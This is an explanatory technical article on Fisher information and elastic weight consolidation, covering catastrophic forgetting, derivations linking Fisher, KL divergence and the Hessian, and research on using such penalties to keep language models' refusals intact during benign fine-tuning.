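# Fisher information as a measure of parameter sensitivity, and its use in regularising fine-tuning

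## Why fine-tuning erases earlier abilities

Training a neural network on a new task tends to damage what it could do before. The best-known use of Fisher information in machine learning is to limit this forgetting. Fisher information measures how much a model's output probabilities change when its parameters change slightly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from DeepMind, uses it to estimate which parameters an earlier skill depends on, and keeps those parameters near their old values while the network learns something new. More recently, researchers have tried EWC on language models, hoping to preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests while a customer trains it for another task.

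### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A language model with a billion parameters is considered small. A network takes an input and computes a probability for each possible output. For example, given a picture of a seven, a small network that classifies handwritten digits might assign 0.6 to "7", 0.3 to "1", and the rest to the other digits. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response.

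Training needs a single number for how badly the network is doing. That number is the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, summed over the training examples:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, xᵢ for an input and yᵢ for its right answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) use the same form of loss for fine-tuning a language model in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, with prompts as the inputs and the desired responses as the answers.

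The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent computes these slopes on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. A setting called the learning rate controls the step size.

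Fine-tuning continues the training of a network that can already do a good deal, using a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A hospital might, for instance, fine-tune a general chat model on medical consultations. Adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of computing power, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices per adapted layer, whose product is the change to that layer's weight matrix (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

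Fine-tuning can erase earlier abilities even when the original weight matrix is frozen and only an addition to it is trained. The model computes with the sum of the two, which is a different set of weights. Removing the addition restores the original model but also removes the new skill.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced EWC, trained a digit-recognition network on two tasks in a row. Both tasks used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Task A scrambled the pixels of every picture with one fixed random shuffle, and task B used a different shuffle. The two tasks are equally hard, but each needs its own solution. The network was trained on A for a fixed time, then on B, with no further training on A's pictures.

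With ordinary gradient descent, performance on task A dropped steeply as soon as training switched to task B, and kept dropping as training continued on B and later tasks. The same team also trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games in turn. With ordinary gradient descent, the agents never learned to play more than one game, and their total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means at least human level at every game.

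When a network that has learned task A is fine-tuned on task B, the loss includes only B's examples, so the gradient doesn't account for damage to A. If A depends heavily on a parameter and changing it would improve performance on B even slightly, gradient descent changes it. Researchers call the resulting sharp decline in an earlier ability catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) are the usual references for the early observations.

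Fine-tuning erases earlier abilities because the network learns the tasks one after another, not because it lacks room for them all. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that forgetting does not occur when training mixes examples of all the tasks, because the weights can then reach values that suit every task.

A two-parameter example shows how this happens. Let u and v be the changes in the parameters since the end of training on A, so that both start at zero. Suppose A's loss is 5u² and B's loss is ½(u + v − 2)². B's loss starts at 2. Its slope is the same for both parameters, so gradient descent on B changes them equally and stops at u = 1, v = 1, where B's loss is zero but A's has risen from 0 to 5. Every point with u + v = 2 is equally good for B, and training ends at the one nearest the starting point. The point u = 0, v = 2 would have kept A's loss at 0, because A depends only on u.

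Real networks probably have many solutions for task B that don't harm performance on task A. Different parameter settings can give the same performance, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a network with far more parameters than it needs is likely to have a solution for B close to its solution for A. Training then has to be steered towards that solution.

### Remedies, and the trouble with an equal pull

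One remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old task into the training data for the new one. This addresses the cause of forgetting directly, because the loss again includes the old task's examples. However, replay requires keeping those examples, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the store grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Some variants avoid the store. *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (McCaffary, 2021), a review of the field, describes one in which a second network generates imitations of the old data. Replay is also harder for language models, because people who download one often have no access to the data used in its earlier training.

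A second approach keeps a copy of the old model and penalises the new one for giving different outputs on the same inputs. A natural penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Learning without Forgetting, which Li and Hoiem published in 2017, applies this approach to the new task's inputs, so it needs no old data. But matching outputs on those inputs does not guarantee a match on very different inputs, which the old task may depend on.

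The remaining idea leaves data and outputs alone and holds the parameters themselves near their old values. In its plainest form, known as L2, training on B minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,i)²

where θ_A, the anchor, is the set of parameter values at the end of training on A. The number λ (lambda) is the penalty strength, which sets how much the penalty counts against the loss on B. One can picture a spring on every parameter, pulling it back towards its old value, with all the springs equally stiff. All this takes is a stored copy of the old parameters.

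In the two-parameter example, the equal springs give these results:

| Penalty strength λ | u and v after training | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 each | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 each | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.2 each | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 18 | 0.1 each | 0.05 | 1.62 |

No value of λ gives low loss on both A and B. A small λ lets fine-tuning on B erase what the model learned from A, while a large λ preserves performance on A but keeps B's loss close to its initial value of 2. No λ reaches the good solution at u = 0, v = 2, because the penalty is as strong for changes in v, which does not affect A, as for changes in u, on which A depends entirely.

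Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found, on the digit tasks, that a network trained with an L2 penalty lost much less performance on A than one trained with plain gradient descent, but could not learn B properly. They attributed the failure to the penalty protecting all weights equally, which leaves little capacity for anything new.

The penalty for changing each parameter should therefore depend on how much that parameter matters to task A. In the toy example, we can read this off the formula. That isn't possible in a network with a billion parameters, so EWC weights each parameter's penalty by an estimate of its Fisher information.

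### Safety behaviour as an earlier ability

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. They train it on example responses and on human judgements about which of two responses is better. The model's safety behaviour is how it responds to harmful requests as a result of this training. Researchers mostly measure it as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that in newer work, researchers also accept safe answers that are not refusals, such as an explanation of why the model cannot help.

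A model learns safety behaviour through training, as it does any other skill, and that behaviour depends on the same parameters that later fine-tuning changes. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats it as a case of the problem above, with safety training as task A and the customer's fine-tuning as task B. The aim is to keep the loss on the safety examples about the same after the customer's training as before. The paper distinguishes between customer data that contains harmful examples and data that is harmless. Training on harmful examples directly contradicts the safety training, so forgetting is only part of the problem. Harmless data does not reward answering harmful requests, so any drop in refusals is a side effect.

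The effect of harmless data is more surprising. It came to wide attention in 2023, when Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data made leading models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explains that customers can fine-tune closed models without access to the weights, by uploading data through an interface the company provides.

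Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a robust estimate of the effect requires several rounds of fine-tuning, generating responses and judging them. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this with 357 models in all in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,000 English prompts and responses, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated the set into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small models with LoRA, three times per setting with different random seeds, and tested each resulting model with 440 harmful requests.

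For English training and English requests, Google's Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. One pass through the harmless data raised that to 44.1% in a cautious LoRA setting and 65.5% in an aggressive one, which multiplies the LoRA addition by a larger factor. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B changed little, rising from 34.5% to 35.0% and 38.4% in the same two settings. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B fell from 83.2% to 66.8% and 69.8%, but it also answered fewer harmless requests afterwards, which suggests that the model got worse in general. General damage does not explain the rises in compliance. Across the training languages, Gemma-3-1B's compliance tended to rise with its score on a general knowledge test, while Llama-3.2-1B's rose as that score fell.

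The models in those comparisons are all tiny by current standards. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) report results for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, again after one pass of LoRA training on harmless data. Averaged over seven benchmarks, 15 of their 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate was 80.3% before fine-tuning. It fell by 2.8 percentage points when the model was trained on maths problems, and by 39.9 when it was trained instead on Dolly, a general instruction set. These are single runs, and the researchers work for the company that makes the software they are presenting, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size. The results also vary widely between benchmarks. After medical fine-tuning, the same Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one and 22.1% in another.

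Some of the damage comes from poorly chosen training settings. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and got unsafe answers to about 16% of harmful prompts. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and a few related settings brought this below 5%, with similar performance on the new task. Some of the apparent damage may also be measurement error. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, some models began to answer everything with a single letter, including harmful requests, and an automatic judge marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. In other runs, harmless fine-tuning made a model safer. A penalty meant to protect safety behaviour therefore has to beat ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings, which is harder than beating the worst cases in the literature.

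## What Fisher information measures: sensitivity and curvature

Statisticians have used Fisher information since the 1920s to measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter. If a small change in the parameter would noticeably change the probabilities of the possible observations, then an observation narrows down the parameter's value well. In a trained network the parameters are known, but the same calculation shows how strongly the output probabilities depend on each of them. EWC uses this measure to weight its penalty.

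### The definition and its two averages

Take an input x and a possible output y. The log-probability log p(y | x, θ) has a slope for each parameter, and together these slopes form its gradient, ∇log p(y | x, θ). A large entry in the gradient means that a small change in that parameter makes y noticeably more or less likely. The Fisher information matrix, or simply the Fisher, is the average outer product of this gradient with itself:

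F = E_(x from D) [ E_(y from the model) [ ∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ ] ]

The outer product of a list of n numbers with itself is an n by n table whose entry in row i, column j is the product of the i-th and j-th numbers. The diagonal entry F_ii is therefore the average squared slope for parameter i, and the other entries describe how pairs of parameters act together.

The two averages run over different things, as van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, spells out. The outer average is over inputs from some distribution D, which somebody has to choose. In EWC, D is the old task's inputs, and in practice a finite set of training examples stands in for it. The inner average is over outputs drawn from the model itself, so an output to which the model gives a probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.3. The right answers in the training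 data play no part. (Using them in place of the model's own outputs gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.)

The slopes are squared so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. Without the squaring, the inner average would always be zero. This is because an output's probability times the slope of its log-probability is the slope of the probability itself, and the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their slopes add up to zero.

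Papers scale the Fisher information differently. Van de Ven averages over the inputs, while Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, sum over them, which makes the matrix N times larger for N inputs. The relative sensitivity of the parameters stays the same, but a given penalty strength λ has a quite different effect. The formulas below use averages for both the loss and the Fisher.

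### From KL divergence to the Fisher

Van de Ven describes the diagonal entries as measuring how much the network's output would change after small changes in each parameter. The KL divergence gives that description a precise meaning. Let δ be the list of changes to the parameters. For one input, the divergence of the moved model from the old one is

KL(old ‖ moved) = Σ_y p(y | θ) [ log p(y | θ) − log p(y | θ + δ) ]

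For a small move, a Taylor expansion approximates the new log-probability by the old one, plus a term for its slope and a term for its curvature:

log p(y | θ + δ) ≈ log p(y | θ) + δᵀ∇log p + ½ δᵀ(∇²log p)δ

Here ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. Putting this into the formula for the divergence cancels the old log-probabilities and leaves

KL ≈ −δᵀ E[∇log p] − ½ δᵀ E[∇²log p] δ

where E is the average over the model's outputs. The slope term is zero, because the average gradient is zero. *A Unified Perspective on Natural Gradient Variational Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) sets out the same expansion term by term. Only the curvature term remains, and one more step turns it into the Fisher. Differentiating log p twice gives

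∇²log p = (∇²p)/p − ∇log p ∇log pᵀ

Averaging (∇²p)/p over the model's outputs cancels the division by p and leaves the sum of ∇²p over all outputs. That sum is the second derivative of 1, which is zero. So −E[∇²log p] equals E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ], the inner average in the definition of the Fisher. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

KL(old ‖ moved) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The error is of third order in δ, so halving a small move cuts the error to about an eighth and the divergence to about a quarter. KL divergence is not symmetric in general, but Martens (2014) points out in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that KL(moved ‖ old) has the same second-order term, so the order of the two models makes little difference for small moves.

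If only parameter i moves, the formula reduces to ½F_ii δᵢ². A parameter with a Fisher value of 4 can therefore move half as far as one with a value of 1 for the same change in the outputs. The matrix also defines a distance between nearby models, which *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives as the square root of twice the KL divergence. Shun-ichi Amari based natural gradient descent, a training method, on this distance in the 1990s, and much of the machine learning literature on Fisher information derives from that work.

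A parameter's Fisher value also depends on its units. Suppose we rewrite a network so that it stores θ/10 and multiplies by 10 before use. The network computes the same function, but a given change in the stored number now has ten times the effect, so the Fisher value of the stored number is 100 times larger. Martens notes that the KL divergence does not depend on how the parameters are expressed, although the matrix does. The meaningful quantity is therefore δᵀFδ, which combines the size of the change with the sensitivity.

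### A single logistic unit

The smallest useful example is a logistic unit, which has one weight θ. It takes a number x and gives the output 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the output 0 with probability 1 − p. The slope of the log-probability is (1 − p)x for the output 1 and −px for the output 0. Squaring these, and weighting each by the probability of its output, gives

F = p(1 − p)²x² + (1 − p)p²x² = p(1 − p)x²

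With x = 1, F is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99. The undecided unit is thus about 25 times as sensitive as the confident one. The table compares the exact KL divergence with the approximation ½Fδ² for a small and a large reduction in the weight:

| p before | Change in θ | p after | Exact KL | ½Fδ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.99 | −0.1 | 0.989 | 0.000051 | 0.000050 |
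| 0.50 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | −4.6 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The approximation is almost perfect for the small move. For the large move, it overstates the change in the unit that starts at 0.5, because that unit is most sensitive at its starting point. It understates the change in the confident unit by a factor of six, because that unit starts on a flat stretch, known as saturation, and then leaves it. The Fisher describes the slopes only at the present parameters, but fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, which may add up to a long move. Martens discusses the same problem for optimisers, which can take very large and very poor steps if they rely on a quadratic approximation too far from the point where it was computed.

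### Sensitivity depends on the inputs

Because of the factor x² in the logistic formula, the same weight can have very different Fisher values depending on the inputs. At θ = 0 the unit gives p = 0.5 for every input, so F is 0.25 for x = 1 and 1 for x = 2. For x = 0, F is zero because the weight has no effect on the output.

With two weights, the choice of inputs also determines which weight looks important. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂))). Both weights stay at zero throughout this example, so only the inputs change. On a task whose inputs all have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the Fisher value is 0.25 for θ₁ and zero for θ₂. On a task with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the values swap. An equal mixture of the two tasks gives 0.125 for each weight.

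A parameter's Fisher value depends on the distribution of inputs used to compute it. Computed on encyclopaedia articles, it measures how sensitive a language model's predictions on those articles are to changes in the parameter. Parameters that govern the model's refusals may have low values on this data because nothing in the articles calls for a refusal. To protect an ability with a Fisher penalty, one therefore needs to compute the Fisher on inputs that exercise that ability.

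### When the Fisher equals the curvature of the loss

The Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature of the old task's loss. If the gradient is zero, a small move δ changes the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The formula for the KL divergence has the same form, with the Fisher F in place of H. Many descriptions of EWC call F the curvature of the old task's loss, but F and H are not the same matrix in general.

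The Fisher is always the Hessian of the KL divergence between the current model and one with shifted parameters, evaluated at the current parameters. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, describe it as the Hessian of a loss whose labels are the network's own outputs. The old task's loss uses labels from the data instead. Martens notes that both matrices average the second derivatives of −log p(y | x, θ), with y drawn from the model for the Fisher and taken from the data for the loss Hessian.

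Splitting the Hessian in two shows how far apart they can be. A network first computes a list of raw scores f(x, θ), often called logits. A fixed function, usually the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the average loss is

H = (1/N) Σₙ Jₙᵀ Aₙ Jₙ + (1/N) Σₙ Σₘ rₙₘ ∇²fₘ(xₙ, θ)

In this formula, Jₙ holds the first derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters, Aₙ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, and rₙₘ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to score m on example n. The sum containing Aₙ is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which captures the curvature of the loss as a function of the scores. The sum containing rₙₘ is the residual part, which captures the curvature of the network itself.

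For a softmax output, Aₙ = diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the vector of probabilities that the model assigns. This expression doesn't depend on the label, so it is the same whether labels come from the data or from the model, and the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher exactly. The same holds for a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, where the loss is the squared error and Aₙ is the identity matrix. Martens proves the equality for exponential-family output distributions in general, provided that the network's scores are their natural parameters. For a classifier, this means counting the softmax as part of the loss rather than the network. Ordinary classifiers and language models with a softmax output satisfy this condition, so their Hessian and Fisher differ only by the residual part.

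The residual part is zero if the model fits the data perfectly, because every rₙₘ is then zero. It is also zero if the scores are linear in the parameters, as in the logistic unit above, because ∇²f is then zero. Finally, it is zero if, for each input, the labels occur exactly as often as the model predicts, because positive and negative errors then cancel.

The Fisher can differ from the Hessian even at a minimum of the loss. For example, a model with one parameter might predict f = θ² and be trained with squared error on a single example whose label is −1. The loss is ½(θ² + 1)², which has its minimum at θ = 0. The Hessian there is 2, but the Fisher, which is the squared slope of f, is (2θ)² = 0. The Fisher captures none of the loss's curvature because the model cannot fit the label, so the error is still nonzero at the minimum.

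Kunstner and colleagues bound the difference between the two matrices. Suppose that the network's scores are β-smooth, which means that no score has a curvature above β or below −β in any direction. Their Proposition 2 then gives, after division by the number of examples,

‖H − F‖ ≤ β · (1/N) Σₙ ‖rₙ‖₁

The left side is the spectral norm, the largest curvature error in any single direction. (The proposition as printed squares this norm, but its proof establishes the bound without the square.) On the right, ‖rₙ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute residuals on example n. For a softmax output, this sum is 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. If the model gives every right answer a probability of 0.9, the two matrices differ by at most 0.2β in any direction, and at 0.99 they differ by at most 0.02β.

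That is only limited reassurance, because nobody knows β for a large network and it could be enormous. The Fisher also shrinks along with the error as a classifier becomes confident. In a logistic unit whose score is a curved function f of one parameter, and whose label is 1, the Fisher is p(1 − p)(f′)² and the residual part is −(1 − p)f″. Both contain the factor 1 − p, so both go to zero as p approaches 1, but their ratio need not. The Fisher's relative error as an estimate of the curvature can therefore stay large even as its absolute error vanishes. Squared error does not have this problem, because its Fisher does not shrink as the fit improves.

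Measurements on large language models suggest that the residual part is not negligible for them either. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian's curvatures for OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, using short passages of Wikipedia text, and found very large negative values. A Fisher is an average of squares and cannot have negative curvature in any direction, so it cannot represent some of the loss's strongest curvature on that text. Granziol and Juarev call their plot of these curvatures only indicative, because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data. They also lacked the resources to repeat the test with datasets of different sizes.

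The Fisher never gives a negative curvature, which is an advantage in a penalty. If a penalty used a Hessian with negative curvature in some direction, it would fall as the parameters moved away from the anchor in that direction, so training could lower the total loss without limit. Martens raises the same objection to using the Hessian in optimisers, and reports that several groups found the Gauss-Newton matrix worked much better in practice.

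### The first-order term

Even an exact Hessian gives the change in the old loss only at a point where its gradient is zero. In general, for a small move δ,

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the old loss. At a minimum g is zero and only the curvature matters. Away from a minimum, the first-order term gᵀδ usually dominates for small moves, and no curvature matrix contains it.

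Suppose that the logistic unit has input x = 1, the label is always 1, and training stopped at p = 0.9. The gradient is −0.1 and the curvature is 0.09. The logit is linear in the weight, so the Fisher and the Hessian agree exactly. Lowering the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 through the first-order term and by 0.00045 through the curvature. The Fisher therefore accounts for only about 4% of the increase in loss, even though it gives the correct curvature.

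The KL divergence has no such term. A model always matches its own present outputs, so its parameters are at a minimum of the divergence whether or not they are at a minimum of the loss. The Fisher is therefore the right matrix for keeping the model's outputs on the old inputs unchanged under small parameter changes, however well the old training went. Using it to keep the old loss low requires two further assumptions, that the residual part is small and that the gradient is close to zero. The second assumption needs checking as much as the first, because large networks often stop training before they reach a minimum and the data used to compute the Fisher may differ from the training data.

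### A few sensitive directions and many flat ones

Sensitivity is not always best described one parameter at a time. If the earlier two-weight logistic unit has both weights at zero and receives inputs x₁ = x₂ = 1, all four entries of the Fisher are 0.25. The output depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising both by the same small amount changes it, but raising one and lowering the other by that amount does not. That direction in the space of weights is completely flat, even though the output is sensitive to each weight on its own.

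Every Fisher matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. When a move combines steps along several eigenvectors, its KL divergence is about the sum of the divergences for the separate steps. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue μ, and a step of length s along it gives a KL divergence of about ½μs². In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.5 for moving both weights together and zero for moving them in opposite directions. The full list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

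Karakida and colleagues found that most eigenvalues of the Fisher in neural networks lie close to zero while a few are much larger, a result that *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) summarises. Researchers see the same pattern in the Hessian. Granziol and Juarev found isolated large eigenvalues in the Hessian of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They estimated curvature by shifting the parameters slightly and comparing gradients, and the large eigenvalues stood apart only for a middle range of shifts. With much smaller or larger shifts, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The evidence for language models is therefore somewhat weaker than for the small image networks on which most of this research was done.

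Kühn and Rosenow offer an explanation for the many flat directions. In a network of two linear layers, one can multiply the first layer's output by any invertible matrix and undo this in the second layer. This changes the weights but not the function, so the Fisher information is exactly zero along every such direction, at any parameters and for any inputs. A network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs has 460 weights, and 400 of the 460 eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix are zero.

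Practical networks are nonlinear. Many use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it still leaves the output unchanged, so this symmetry remains exact. The other symmetries become approximate, which produces small eigenvalues where the linear network has zeros.

They tested this on a network with 410,880 parameters, trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They rescaled the inputs so that 100 directions of variation counted equally and the rest hardly at all. A linear copy of the network should then have 900 sensitive directions, or 0.2% of the total: 100 for the inputs times 9 for the outputs, since the tenth probability follows from the other nine. In the trained ReLU network, all but nine of the 900 directions of highest curvature had almost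 no overlap with the linear copy's flat directions. The directions next in order of curvature lay almost entirely within those flat directions. The boundary was less sharp with the original inputs. The network was simple and classified only 53% of test pictures correctly, so the exact count should not be applied to modern architectures.

The flat directions in that comparison are of two kinds, which differ in how they can be used for new learning. Moving the parameters along 383,232 of them leaves the linear copy's outputs unchanged on every possible input. Moving along the other 26,748 changes the outputs only for kinds of variation that are nearly absent from the rescaled photographs, so these directions could matter a great deal on different photographs.

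Computing the Fisher from a small sample of inputs produces further flat directions of this second kind. Martens gives an upper limit on the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which for a ten-class network is nine per input, so a Fisher computed from 1,000 pictures has at most 9,000. For the CIFAR-10 network, more than 400,000 directions would therefore appear exactly flat, even if moving the parameters along them changed the network's predictions on pictures outside the sample.

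### Insensitive does not mean unimportant

A network can depend heavily on a parameter with a low Fisher value, because Fisher information measures sensitivity only to small changes. The confident logistic unit is an example. Its weight of about 4.6 has a Fisher value of only 0.0099, so changing the weight's second decimal place barely affects p. Setting the weight to zero, however, takes p from 0.99 to 0.5, making both outcomes equally likely.

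Symmetries can also create flat directions among parameters that the network may need. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so this direction is perfectly flat. But setting either group of weights to zero switches the unit off.

Averaging over inputs can also hide importance. A direction with a curvature of 50 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest has an average curvature of only 0.05. That is well below the average for a direction with a curvature of 1 on every input, even though the first direction matters fifty times as much on that one input. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. The researchers split weight matrices into components and ordered them by curvature, using K-FAC, an approximation to the Hessian. Individual memorised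 passages had high curvature, but each in a different direction, so averaged over many examples, the directions used for memorised text were flatter than those used for general abilities. Arithmetic and factual recall also relied on low-curvature components, and suffered when the researchers removed them.

This result does not contradict the KL formula, because the Fisher describes small parameter changes and removing a component is a much larger one. But it shows that a network can store abilities in directions with low average Fisher information. A penalty weighted by the average Fisher constrains those directions only weakly, so training on a new task can move the parameters far along them.

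The KL divergence also counts changes in the output probabilities that nobody would mind. For example, a language model might start to open its refusals with "I'm sorry" instead of "Sorry". The parameters behind that choice of words can have high Fisher values, but holding them in place limits how well the model can learn the new task and protects nothing of value.

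## Elastic weight consolidation: the penalty and its derivation

EWC trains a network on task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,i)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θ_A is the anchor, and Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher value of parameter i, computed on task A's inputs after training on A has finished. The factor Fᵢ is the only difference from the L2 penalty. If each parameter is pictured as held by a spring, Fᵢ sets the stiffness of that spring, which is why Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) called the method "elastic". "Consolidation" comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way for months, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which selectively erasing the strengthened synapses also erased the skill. This gave them the idea of protecting some connections more than others, and they used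 Bayes' rule to work out how much protection each one should get.

### From Bayes' rule to a quadratic penalty

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about the parameters with a probability distribution. The distribution before seeing any data is the prior, p(θ), and the distribution after seeing data D is the posterior, p(θ | D). Bayes' rule connects them:

log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D)

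The term log p(D | θ) is the negative of the training loss summed over the examples. Minimising this loss therefore finds the most probable parameters if the prior is uniform.

Now split the data into D_A for task A and D_B for task B. Assume that the two sets are independent once θ is known, so that the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Applying Bayes' rule to A and then to B gives

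log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The posterior after task A is now the prior for task B. The last term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect training. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues printed it as log p(D_B), a harmless error that *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) corrected.) The derivation so far is exact. Task A's data enter only through p(θ | D_A), so a learner that could store this whole distribution could discard the data without loss.

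Nobody can compute or store that distribution for a neural network. EWC puts a Gaussian in its place, using the Laplace approximation. This expands −log p(θ | D_A) to second order around its lowest point. EWC ignores the original prior, so the lowest point is the minimum of A's loss, which is assumed to be where training on A ended. The slope there is zero, and only the curvature remains:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + (N_A/2) (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A)

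N_A is the number of examples in task A and H is the Hessian of A's average loss. The right side is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian centred on θ_A with precision (inverse variance) N_A H. High precision in a direction means that task A's data constrain the parameters tightly in that direction.

This step assumes that training on A reached a minimum and that A's loss stays close to quadratic over the whole distance that training on B will move the parameters. Huszár notes that under certain regularity conditions the approximation becomes exact with unlimited data. With finite data it tends to make the posterior too narrow.

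The next step is to replace the Hessian H with the Fisher F, which needs only first derivatives. According to Huszár, this replacement assumes that the network predicts task A's answers almost perfectly.

Huszár also shows that by ignoring the prior, EWC leaves out a minimum penalty coefficient for every parameter. A Gaussian prior, which corresponds to weight decay, would add the same constant to each parameter's coefficient. EWC lacks this constant, so a parameter with a Fisher value of zero can move without any penalty.

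Finally, EWC drops every off-diagonal entry of F to save memory. In one of the digit experiments, the network had two hidden layers of 400 units each and about 478,000 parameters. Its full Fisher has about 229 billion entries and would take up 0.9 terabytes at four bytes each, while the diagonal takes up less than 2 megabytes. This step assumes that task A's data constrain each parameter separately, so that a change in one parameter can never make up for a change in another.

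Adding task B's summed loss, N_B L_B, and dividing everything by N_B gives the EWC loss at the start of this section, with λ = N_A/N_B. Bayes' rule therefore gives λ = 1 for two equally large datasets. In practice, Kirkpatrick and colleagues use λ to set how important the old task is compared with the new one, and choose it by experiment. Huszár describes it as a replacement for the sample size that gives better control over the approximation. Because λ multiplies all the Fisher values equally, tuning it can compensate if they are all too small by the same factor, but not if they are wrong relative to each other.

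### A stand-in for the KL divergence

The penalty can also be interpreted without Bayes' rule. It is λ times the small-move approximation to the KL divergence, ½δᵀFδ, with the off-diagonal entries of F dropped, where δ is the move away from the anchor. Training with EWC therefore means learning task B while keeping the network's outputs on task A's inputs roughly unchanged. This interpretation doesn't require training on A to have reached a minimum, but it still requires the move to be small and the diagonal to approximate the full matrix reasonably well.

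Penalising the KL divergence directly would require running task A's inputs through the network throughout training on B and comparing the results with the old model's outputs. EWC needs those inputs only once, to compute the Fisher information. After that, it stores an anchor and a Fisher value for each parameter, in addition to the parameter's current value. A company could in principle publish the anchors and Fisher values with a model and keep the data private.

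Huszár calls the penalty a locally correct proxy for task A's loss, so minimising the sum of the penalty and task B's loss approximates training on both tasks at once. The penalty's value does not indicate when the parameters have moved too far for the proxy to hold, because nothing computed during training on B involves task A's examples. Checking this requires testing the network on task A again.

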